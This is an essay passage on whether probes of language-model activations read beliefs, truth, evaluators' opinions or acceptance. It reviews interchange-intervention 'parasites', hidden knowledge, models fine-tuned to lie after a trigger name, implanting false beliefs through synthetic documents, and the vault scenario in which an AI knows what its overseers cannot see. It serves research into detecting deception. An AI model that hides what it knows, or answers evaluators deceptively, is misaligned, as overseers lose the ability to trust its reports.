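The researchers looked for parasites in pretrained models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activation, apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swap one of those two.

In Pythia-1b, they trained such maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 new pairs for testing. The maps had strong effects across the layers. The experiment also worked in Qwen2-1.5b, where the swap at the best layer multiplied the odds of the wanted verb form by about 17, and a plain rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may be finding parasites there too.

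This parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verbs. The second case study concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and the researchers suggested that language models do the same. If a model has a carry variable, replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums. Rotations had failed to find the variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible maps found something that behaved like it.

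Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to think it was a parasite. They moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

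They also deleted the two coordinates from the activations, which lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need the coordinates, but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

The most convincing test trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by a number other than ten. This worked for every number from one to nine, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying has no special connection with adding seven, so that connection must have come from the maps, and the connection with ten could have come from them too. Llama may still have a carry variable, for instance in a nonlinear form, but the original alignment is poor evidence for it.

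According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024. It arises when an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant direction, which affects the output but doesn't normally vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful because they use directions that don't affect the later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions.

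The example with long and short statements supports that reply. If the later layers respond only to h₁ − h₂, they ignore any change along (1, 1). The network stores truth along (2, 0), which has a component in that ignored direction, but changing the activations along (2, 0) is still the natural way to change what the network has recorded. A parasite is unfaithful because the two directions it joins are unrelated in the network, whether or not the later layers ignore one of them.

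This is a serious problem for truth. Suppose a network answers quiz questions according to popular opinion but also contains a record of what is true, perhaps left over from pretraining, that no later layer uses. On questions where most people are right, a linear map could read the unused record and write to the direction that makes the network output "true". The algorithm with the inner variable "p is true" would then have a high IIA, and the definition would attribute beliefs to the network based on a record that doesn't affect its answers.

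This parasite would also be harder to recognise than the one about gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two signs that directions are independent: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or they don't interact in the network's computation. Only the second sign can be used here, because truth and the answer "true" are closely related concepts, and an honest network ought to connect them.

### Does every system implement every computation?

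Philosophers had already met this problem when they asked when a physical object, such as a brain, carries out a computation. An early answer required some mapping from the object's states to the computation's states under which the computation's states occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on this account every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose the automaton goes from A to B and back to A. A rock's physical state changes slightly from minute to minute, so we can call its state in the first minute A, in the second B and in the third A again. John Searle made a similar argument.

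Chalmers replied that an implementation has to mirror the structure of the computation, not just one sequence of states. Each component of the computation's states has to correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do, including in states the system could have been in but wasn't. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because our labels don't specify what it would have done if it had started in B.

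Interchange interventions test this kind of counterfactual, yet a network passes all of them under the theorem's alignment map. So requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough if the mapping is unrestricted. A defender of Chalmers could object that the map's coordinates mix together every neuron in a layer, so they are not parts of the network. If only groups of neurons count as parts, this objection succeeds. But then the trained network in which the variables appeared only after a rotation wouldn't implement its algorithm either, and neither would most networks that spread information over many neurons.

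Geiger and colleagues make the choice of permitted translations explicit. On their account, a system implements a computation relative to a class of translations if some translation in that class re-describes the system so that groups of the new variables behave like the computation's variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate what a permissive class of translations would allow with a circuit that decides whether two pairs of bits are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One inner variable records whether the first pair matches. The other records the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four bits at once, without checking the second pair separately. Together, the two variables determine whether the second pair matches, so an invertible translation can present the circuit as if it checked each pair and then compared the results. Overwriting "the first pair matches"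 in this description would require fixing one variable of the real circuit and rewiring the other to depend only on the second pair. They use the example to ask whether such a circuit really implements the two-step algorithm.

They think the answer depends on what we want computational explanations to do, and that generalization and prediction are the best guide to it. They also suggest that attributing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. This gives a reason to prefer one class of translations to another, though it doesn't identify a correct class. For example, an alignment that works only for the interventions used to find it doesn't help predict the effects of other interventions.

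### How much the restrictions restore

Limiting V to linear maps makes alignment much more informative. In the networks whose algorithm was known, linear maps favoured the right algorithm where nonlinear maps could not, and in Pythia they became more successful as the model improved. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say these results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they cannot formally justify the inference. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise a researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and none of the criteria proposed for choosing a probe determines how to make that trade-off.

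Allowing only linear maps could miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. In 2025 they knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly, so this may be a small problem for belief. Parasites are the bigger worry, since they need only linear maps and the restriction therefore doesn't exclude them.

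Testing a map on new inputs rules out the lookup tables used in the triviality proof. In the original Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear ones did fairly well. Testing with new names therefore restores the difference between a network that has learned a task and one that hasn't, without banning nonlinear maps.

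Testing on new inputs doesn't restore the difference between two algorithms that give the same answers, because the nonlinear maps that fitted both formulas for X, Y and Z passed that test too. Parasites also generalize to new inputs. In one experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B read short reviews and judged whether they were positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make this judgement depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in the map's training, it multiplied the odds of the wanted answer by 37. The model already distinguishes food from entertainment in these words, so a parasite that relies on the distinction works on them as well.

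A simple further requirement is that the network's output match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. This exposes the gender parasite, because the model outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", while the algorithm outputs "are". It doesn't expose the carry parasite, since Llama adds correctly. It also doesn't expose a parasite that reads an unused record of truth in a network that usually answers correctly.

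Prediction is a stronger test if it covers new kinds of behaviour as well as new inputs. The algorithm at the start of this section is too simple for this, because B alone determines the answer. We could add a second variable for whether the prompt asks for an honest answer or a lie, and have the algorithm reverse its answer for a lie. We could then train the alignment map at the end of the statement using only prompts that ask for honest answers, keep it fixed, and test it on the other tasks suggested for the use condition. A parasite that writes to the direction for saying "true" would fail when the prompt asked for a lie.

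This would make the verdict depend much more on the network, because the map could not learn the answers to the later tests. But one kind of parasite could still pass every test. Suppose a network has a record of what is true that it never uses, and a separate state that it uses to answer, lie and make choices. A map could read from the record and write to the state. Every swap would then have the effects that a change of belief should have, but the map's reading would be wrong about the network's belief whenever that belief was false. The network's honest answers on those statements would contradict the reading, so anyone who trusted the map would mistake them for lies.

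## Telling a false belief from a faulty probe

If a probe classifies "Penguins can fly" as true, either the network has a false belief about penguins or the probe is wrong about what the network believes. The decoding definition can't distinguish these cases because it treats the output of the best decoder in V as the network's belief. Any falsehood that scores above τ therefore counts as a false belief, and a network that asserts it counts as making an honest mistake. If the probe were wrong about that sentence, the definition would misclassify a lie this way.

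Training the decoder makes such errors more likely, because researchers label statements by whether they are true and not by whether the network believes them. Suppose again that a network has an accurate record of which statements are true but never uses it, and that its beliefs are correct for 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones in a balanced dataset. A decoder that reads only the network's beliefs has an average loss of at least 0.47 bits, while one that reads the unused record can get close to zero. The definition picks the decoder with the lowest loss, so here it picks one that reads the unused record instead of the network's beliefs.

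A decoder may outperform the network even without such a record. If most of the network's errors are popular misconceptions, and its activations also encode which statements are popular, the best decoder may learn to give the opposite answer from the network on those statements.

Researchers could instead train the probe only on statements that the network gets right. Truth and belief would then agree on every example, so the labels would fit both equally well. The decoder family and the training procedure would determine whether the probe followed truth or belief on new statements.

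### Why information leaves no room for error

Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to explain how a physical state can be about something. Fred Dretske argued that a system must carry information about the world to represent it, as smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. A state can't carry the information that p when p is false, so carrying information can't by itself explain error.

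*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue about interpretability research, describes someone who sees a cow through the window at night and mistakes it for a horse. If their "horse" state occurs both for horses and for cows at night, it carries the information "horse, or cow at night", which is true of the cow they saw. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Similarly, if a network produces the same pattern of activations for truths and popular misconceptions, that pattern perfectly indicates "true or a popular misconception".

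Weaker notions of information, such as mutual information, allow exceptions but don't determine which cases are errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first, this person may reach left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain why they are mistaken.

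Dretske's solution was to say that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period. The state can later occur without that thing, and it is then wrong. A network's training also ends, but language models still make mistakes at that point, so they may have no pattern of activations that coincides perfectly with truth.

### Content from function

Other philosophers start from the fact that things with functions can malfunction. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to. On Ruth Millikan's account, it has this function because pumping blood helped ancestral creatures survive, which explains why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that doesn't explain why they exist, so it isn't their function. Similarly, if a brain state has the function of representing horses, it misrepresents when a cow sets it off.

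Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, which is the selection process in a neural network, meets this kind of requirement. On such an account, researchers would need to find out both what an activation pattern correlates with and what training optimised it for.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, which Harding uses as an illustration, gives tasks a similar role. A component represents a property if it carries information about it and this information helps explain how the system performs a task. The task must be a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A representation is incorrect if it leads the system to process an input as though the input had a property that it lacks.

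Function-based accounts allow for error, but it is hard to say which function a language model's states have. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and people often repeat popular misconceptions in writing. When a state activates on a misconception, it is working correctly if it was useful in training because it marked what writers tend to assert, but it is in error if it was useful because it marked what is true. Later training may reward something else, and Harding notes that these successive stages make it harder to decide which task matters.

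A reader of the dialogue objected that we don't have a history of selection in mind when we call a perception mistaken, and proposed looking at predictions instead. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it. Predictions seem closer to what a definition of belief needs. If a network marks "Penguins can fly" as true and then predicts that penguins will escape from an enclosure without a roof, the prediction gives us evidence of a false belief without relying on the probe or the network's training history.

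Baker and colleagues also describe a way to introduce error by restricting the decoder. Two classes of input may be separable in principle but not by a linear decoder. If we assume that the network can use only linearly decodable information, the best linear decoder's mistakes may count as the network's misrepresentations. This is a poor account of false belief unless the network's later layers are also limited to linear decoding. Otherwise, adding a hidden layer to the decoder would remove the network's mistakes without changing the network.

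### The dispute over misrepresentation

Harding includes misrepresentation among the criteria because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can misrepresent parts of speech.

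In Harding's test, the experimenter edits the activation so that probes for part of speech move towards the correct label, "noun". This must happen for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, while probes for other properties give about the same results as before. If BERT then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no representation to correct.

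We could apply the same test to a network that answers "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If a probe classifies "Penguins can fly" as true, and pushing the activation towards "false" changes the answer to "no", that is evidence of a false belief. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found something the network doesn't use.

The test is harder to interpret when the network may be deceptive. Suppose a deceptive network wrongly believes that penguins can fly. When asked whether they can, it answers "no", which happens to be right. Correcting its belief would make it answer "yes", which is wrong. Harding measures improvement relative to the system's task, so the experimenter would have to know that the network's aim was to deceive.

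*Representation in large language models* argues that misrepresentation and failure don't always occur together. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on the highways. Likewise, a network could have false beliefs that never affect its performance on the tasks we test. This is a good reason not to infer accurate representation from success. The paper also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false, but this doesn't help with belief, because beliefs can be false.

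Herrmann and Levinstein have a good case that the condition is redundant once we have found a representation that marks sentences as true or false, but a decoding definition can fail it. If V is unrestricted, for instance, the network can't be mistaken, so the condition rules out some choices of V. However, even a badly fitted probe meets the condition by making mistakes, and the condition doesn't tell us whether those mistakes are the network's.

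### Accuracy and charity

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, the accuracy of outright beliefs depends on how many are true, while degrees of belief should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one on which forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Their main reason for the condition is that attributing beliefs to a network should help explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones.

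The accuracy condition is closely related to the principle of charity in the philosophy of interpretation. Donald Davidson argued that we can't begin to interpret a speaker unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true. If we didn't know the speaker's language, we would start by assuming they were right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy. Likewise, the condition applies only to suitable questions, so a network can have many false beliefs about other questions.

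David Lewis's version of the principle allows for reasonable mistakes. We should attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this is philosophically appealing, because whoever controls a network's training data could trick it into terrible beliefs. They still prefer accuracy as the standard, because it is hard to know which falsehoods a network should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. But they suggest that reasonableness may be a better standard for a network trained on curated or synthetic text.

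We can use charity to find a candidate for the network's beliefs, but not to determine whether a particular error is the network's or the probe's. Herrmann and Levinstein propose establishing a method on true beliefs and then extending it to systematically false ones. This works only if the network represents the falsehoods it believes in the same way as the truths it believes. We can't check this with the accuracy test, because that test uses questions on which the network should be right.

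### When probes and outputs disagree

Some researchers thought that a language model might be lying if a probe on its activations gave better answers than the model itself. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were modest models even then. It compared each model's most probable answers with those of a linear probe on yes-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK).

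| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, model's answer | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-J, weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model are each better on different questions. In what they called "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, though they did not claim that the model intended to deceive anyone. Only CREAK had a significant number of these cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

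Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning its confidence was closer to how often it was right. This may be because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the models on none. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ.

In these experiments, a probability near ½ could mean that the network has no definite belief, or that it has one the linear probe can't read. Liu and colleagues note that some information must be encoded nonlinearly, because combining the probe with the model's answers often worked better than the probe alone. They conclude that most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers arise because the two reach their predictions by different routes. Neither route is obviously the one that reveals what the network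 believes.

### Propositions about a passage

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) put the facts in the prompt to avoid uncertainty about what the model knows. Each passage described two people and gave each person's country of residence, job and a food they liked. They wanted to recover all six facts from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a chatbot version of Llama 2.

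They first trained linear probes to recognise names, countries, jobs and foods. To work out who lived where, they looked for a part of the activation space in which a person's activation resembles those of the facts about that person. When they swapped this part of the activations between two people, the model attributed each person's country to the other, so the model uses this information.

They trained the probes only on English sentences with a fixed form, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations. In some tests they added the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In another test, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. The score in the table, the Jaccard index, is the number of propositions in both the correct set and the recovered set, divided by the number in either.

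| Passage | Model's answers | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed form | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fixed form, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after fine-tuning to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

So the activations still contained most of the facts in the passages when the model's answers were wrong. But after the fine-tuning, the probe recovered all six facts in only 9% of the Spanish passages.

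Feng and colleagues take the propositions in the passage as the ground truth for what the model believes about it. This is plausible for a model that normally answers comprehension questions correctly, but the model may represent what a passage says without believing it, just as a person can remember a story they think is false.

Feng and colleagues also tested passages that gave people's genders and jobs. When the pairings went against stereotypes, both the probe and the model's answers became less accurate, though the probe's accuracy fell much less. They suggest that bias partly affects how the model connects people to their attributes, and partly how it uses those connections to answer. If so, some of the probe's errors are accurate readings of the model's mistakes. But a flaw in the probe could produce the same scores. Changing the decoded connection to see whether the model's answer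 improves would help decide between these explanations.

### Hidden knowledge

A model may also fail to express what it knows when nobody has told or trained it to answer wrongly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. Given a question q, pair every correct answer a with every plausible incorrect answer ã. The model's knowledge is

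K = the share of pairs for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã),

where S is a score computed from the model. A full measurement also averages K over different wordings of the question. The score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than a set margin.

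One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is misleading. They scored each of Gemma 2 9B's possible answers by the probability that the model generates it, by the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and with a linear probe.

| Answer | Generating it | Answering "True" | Probe |
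| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **1** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 1 and the model counts as knowing the answer perfectly. But under a decoding definition with τ = 0.8, the model believes neither correct answer. The probe's score of 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" counts as no opinion, and its score of 0.080 for "Volvo" counts as disbelief.

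Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

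A much stricter test required that the model never produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and give the reference answer a probability below 0.01, while the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. On average, 7.2% of the questions met this test. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates.

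Gekhman and colleagues also tried to make the probe's labels match what the model knew. They assumed that a model probably knows an answer if it produces that answer when always choosing the most likely next token, so they used such correct answers as positive examples and paired each with an incorrect answer sampled from the same model. This reduces the risk of rewarding a probe for facts that the model lacks, but the positive examples are also answers that the model is likely to generate. However, the probe ranked some correct answers first even though the model almost never generated them, which suggests that it learned more than to detect the model's most likely answer.

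The definition does not cover false beliefs, however. K depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a model that is certain BMW makes the bus would have the same K as one that produces the same ranking by chance. Gekhman and colleagues also leave out knowledge of related facts, such as whether the model knows that the Volvo B58 is a bus. Such knowledge could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a lucky or unlucky guess.

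Hidden knowledge doesn't seem to be confined to small models. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that frontier models encode nearly all facts but struggle to recall many of them. So a model isn't necessarily lying when its output disagrees with a probe. When Gemma answers "BMW", it may be unable to retrieve the correct answer it has encoded, much as people can have a name on the tip of their tongue.

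### Models with known errors

To test whether a probe reads belief or truth, researchers need cases where they know the two differ. One approach is to train a model to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually gave the correct answer even when the model did not. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

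We can count the probe as right about the model's beliefs only if we assume that the fine-tuning changed what the model said and not what it believed. This is a natural assumption, since the model still answers correctly when the prompt doesn't mention Bob. But the name might also change what the model believes for that prompt, or lead it to play a character who makes mistakes. If the model believed its wrong answers after reading "Bob", a probe that kept giving the right ones would be a bad belief probe.

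Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs. Their most successful method fine-tunes a model on documents, written by a language model, in which the false claim is true. To measure how deeply the model believed the claim, they tested whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged. They also used linear probes to compare the model's representations of the claim and of genuine knowledge. Many implanted claims did well on these tests. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

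When a probe classifies an implanted claim as false, either the model never came to believe the claim or the probe is still detecting what the model knew before. The probe alone can't show which, because using it to check both the implant and itself would be circular. The behavioural tests provide separate evidence. If a model relies on a false claim in many tasks and defends it under pressure, but the probe classifies the claim as false, we have good reason to suspect the probe. The accuracy condition is also unreliable here, because the researchers chose the training data to make the model wrong.

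Neither kind of experiment is enough alone, but the two would work well together. The same probe could be tested on a model trained to err after "Bob" and on a model with a successfully implanted false belief:

| What the probe reads | Its verdict on Bob's false answer | Its verdict on the implanted falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | False | False |
| What the model will answer | True | True |
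| Belief | False | True |

The last row assumes that the model doesn't believe Bob's answers and does believe the implanted claim. A probe with this pattern of results would pass a test that a pure truth probe and a pure answer probe would both fail. The test can't define belief, because its assumptions are about belief, but the model's behaviour in several other tasks can provide evidence for those assumptions without using the probe.

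### What a human evaluator would think

Even a probe that passed both tests might have learned to predict what a human evaluator would think of a statement instead of what the network believes, because its training labels come from people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu made this problem widely known in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge from camera footage whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people think it is safe. A probe trained on those people's labels could learn to read either the AI's knowledge or the people's opinion, because the two agree whenever the footage isn't misleading.

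The labels may even favour a decoder for the evaluators' opinion over one for the network's beliefs. Suppose a network has correct beliefs about every statement in a balanced dataset and also represents what the evaluators would think. If the evaluators mislabel 2% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones, a decoder for their opinion matches every label and can get its loss close to zero, while a decoder for the network's beliefs can't get below 0.14 bits per label. More labels from the same people would only make this difference easier to detect. Training on human ratings may also lead a network to represent what the raters think, since that helps it predict which answers they will prefer.

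This rival differs from the general worry about popular opinion because it concerns the opinion of whoever supplies the labels. Replacing the evaluators with better-informed people would correct some labels, but a probe could then learn to predict the new evaluators' judgments. Friedl and colleagues have proved an impossibility theorem about eliciting knowledge in situations like this.

Some experiments can rule out particular evaluators. In the experiments with Bob, the probes did fairly well on questions harder than those they were trained on, which would be surprising if they predicted the opinion of someone who could answer only the easier ones. Feng and colleagues trained their probes on English text and fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly in Spanish, where an English-speaking user would be less likely to notice. The probes still recovered many of the facts, so they were not predicting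 what a reader with no Spanish would think, though they could have been predicting what a bilingual reader would think.

A more direct test would give the network information that the evaluators lack. In the vault example, we could let the AI read a weight sensor under the diamond and train the probe on labels from evaluators who see only the footage. If we then stage a theft with a picture in front of the camera, a belief probe should classify "The diamond is in the vault" as false, and a probe for the evaluators' opinion should classify it as true. We would first have to check that the AI understands the sensor, for instance by testing whether it raises the alarm when the weight drops. Otherwise the AI might share the evaluators' mistake, and a perfect belief probe would give the same result as a probe for their opinion.

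## Belief, acceptance and role-play

The AI guarding the diamond might treat it as stolen without believing that it is. If a false alarm does little harm and a theft does a lot, it makes sense to raise the alarm at every drop in weight, even if most drops come from a faulty sensor. A probe that classified "The diamond is in the vault" as false would then be detecting a precautionary state that guides what the AI does, rather than a belief.

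A decoder that reads a proposition from an activation doesn't thereby show what attitude the network takes to it. Chalmers points out that an AI system could represent an earthquake because it believes that one has happened or because it wants one. At least four attitudes could make a network mark p as true:

- **Belief:** the network takes p to be the case.
- **Acceptance:** it relies on p in deciding what to do, whether or not it believes p.
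- **Supposition:** it takes p as a starting point for reasoning, as when someone supposes that it is raining and concludes that, if so, the match will be cancelled.
- **Attribution:** it represents some speaker or character as believing p.

They tend to respond differently when circumstances change:

| Change | Belief | Acceptance | Supposition | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence against p appears | Weakens | May stay | Stays | Stays, unless the speaker learns of it |
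| Wrongly relying on p becomes costly | Stays | May lapse | Stays | Stays |
| The task or exercise ends | Stays | May lapse | Lapses | Stays |

### Whether probes can exclude acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that present probes cannot tell belief from acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Their argument runs as follows:

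1. Researchers look for beliefs by checking whether a state meets conditions such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four.
2. Acceptances can meet such conditions too. They influence output, can occur in any subject area and have to fit together to some extent.
3. Philosophers distinguish the two by whether the state stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence, as beliefs do, or varies with practical stakes, as acceptances do.
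4. A probe trained on true and false statements shows roughly whether activations correlate with the labels, which is too coarse to reveal these differences.
5. A successful probe therefore leaves open the possibility that the network only accepts what the probe reads.

People often accept things that are false, but this does little to weaken the second premise as it applies to accuracy. Researchers test accuracy on simple facts with nothing at stake, where a network would have little reason to accept anything it didn't believe.

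The third premise is more doubtful. Friedman and Duede themselves mention fragmented beliefs, like David Lewis's about Princeton, so variation across contexts doesn't show that a state is an acceptance unless the stakes caused the variation.

One reply to the fourth premise is that it describes the usual training data rather than probes themselves, and researchers could vary stakes and evidence separately. Suppose a model reads an inspection report on a bridge and then the statement "The bridge will hold the vehicle". The report can be reassuring or worrying, and the vehicle can be an empty lorry or a full school bus of the same weight. The model's belief about the statement should change with the report but not with the vehicle.

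On ordinary facts, a network would rely on exactly what it believes, so a probe could be detecting either belief or reliance, just as it could be detecting either truth or popular opinion. When the report is reassuring but the bus is full, the network might believe the statement and still not rely on it. Adding such cases to the training data, with labels that match the report, would make the probe more likely to track belief.

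Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design a suitable dataset, though they call this a research task in itself. But a probe trained on labels that follow the report may simply learn to read the report. It would be safer to train the probe on other subjects, keep it fixed, and see whether its score changes with the passengers. Researchers would also have to check that the model recommends the crossing less often for the bus. If the recommendation stays the same, the passengers may not have affected the model, and we could learn nothing from a steady score. The reply therefore works only if researchers combine probes with tests of behaviour, which is close to what Friedman and Duede recommend.

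A test of whether a state responds to evidence would also need more than one piece of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that two states that produce the same answer can differ in how much new evidence it takes to change that answer.

### Premises in the prompt

A model could believe, suppose or disregard a claim in its prompt. Schouten and colleagues compared prompts that labeled a set of premises correct with prompts that labeled the same premises incorrect. The label should affect a model's judgment of a conclusion if the model relies on the label, but not if it relies on its own judgment of the premises.

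In Llama-2-7b, one probe assigned an average probability of 0.78 to answers that followed from the premises when the prompt labeled the premises correct, 0.59 when it labeled them incorrect and 0.50 when it omitted them. The researchers had trained this probe without premises, so even a truth direction found on isolated statements responds to assertions in the prompt. But random characters in place of the premises changed the probe's output about as much, on average, as the real premises did.

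They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B, and found that the one trained to follow instructions was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

This could be either supposition or belief based on testimony. To find out, an experimenter could tell the model to suppose that New York is in the southern hemisphere and ask when the city's shortest day falls. The experimenter could then end the exercise and ask for help packing for a December trip there. If the probe still classified the premise as true and the model recommended summer clothes, supposition would be a poor explanation.

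### Other people's beliefs

Language models also represent what characters believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave two 7-billion-parameter models stories in which a character might have a false belief. Linear probes could decode whether a statement was true according to the character and whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that larger models and fine-tuned ones represented characters' beliefs better, but the representations were sensitive to the prompt's wording. Representations of the observer's view were more stable, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

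The observer knows what is true in the story, and a model can keep track of that without believing that the events took place. The observer's view therefore need not be the model's own belief, although the title of the first paper calls it that.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied where a model separates a character's belief from the facts. Their prompts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used distributed alignment search, restricted to rotations, to find a small part of the activation space that controlled the colour the model gave for Anna's belief. Intervening on the same part also changed the model's answer about the real colour, with 89% to 95% of the full effect. This part therefore holds a colour but doesn't mark it as Anna's belief or as fact. A separate part, where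 the model processes the question, selects which colour to report.

The model can also infer the character's belief from what the character saw. Changing which of two painters an observer had watched changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases, which is how an attribution should respond to evidence. Rotations can still pick up parasite features, but deleting the parts that do the selecting also affected the model's ordinary answers, and an artefact of the swaps would not explain that.

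The same researchers' companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that parts of the activation space found for one kind of context, such as belief, fiction, the past or a hypothetical, also controlled the others, and that belief had no mechanism of its own. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states are beliefs in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

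This makes the choice of where to decode more important for a decoding definition. A decoder applied where the model stores the colour could output "blue", and the network would then count as having a belief that only Anna holds. Information about whose view it is becomes available only later, when the model has a question to answer.

### The role-play experiment

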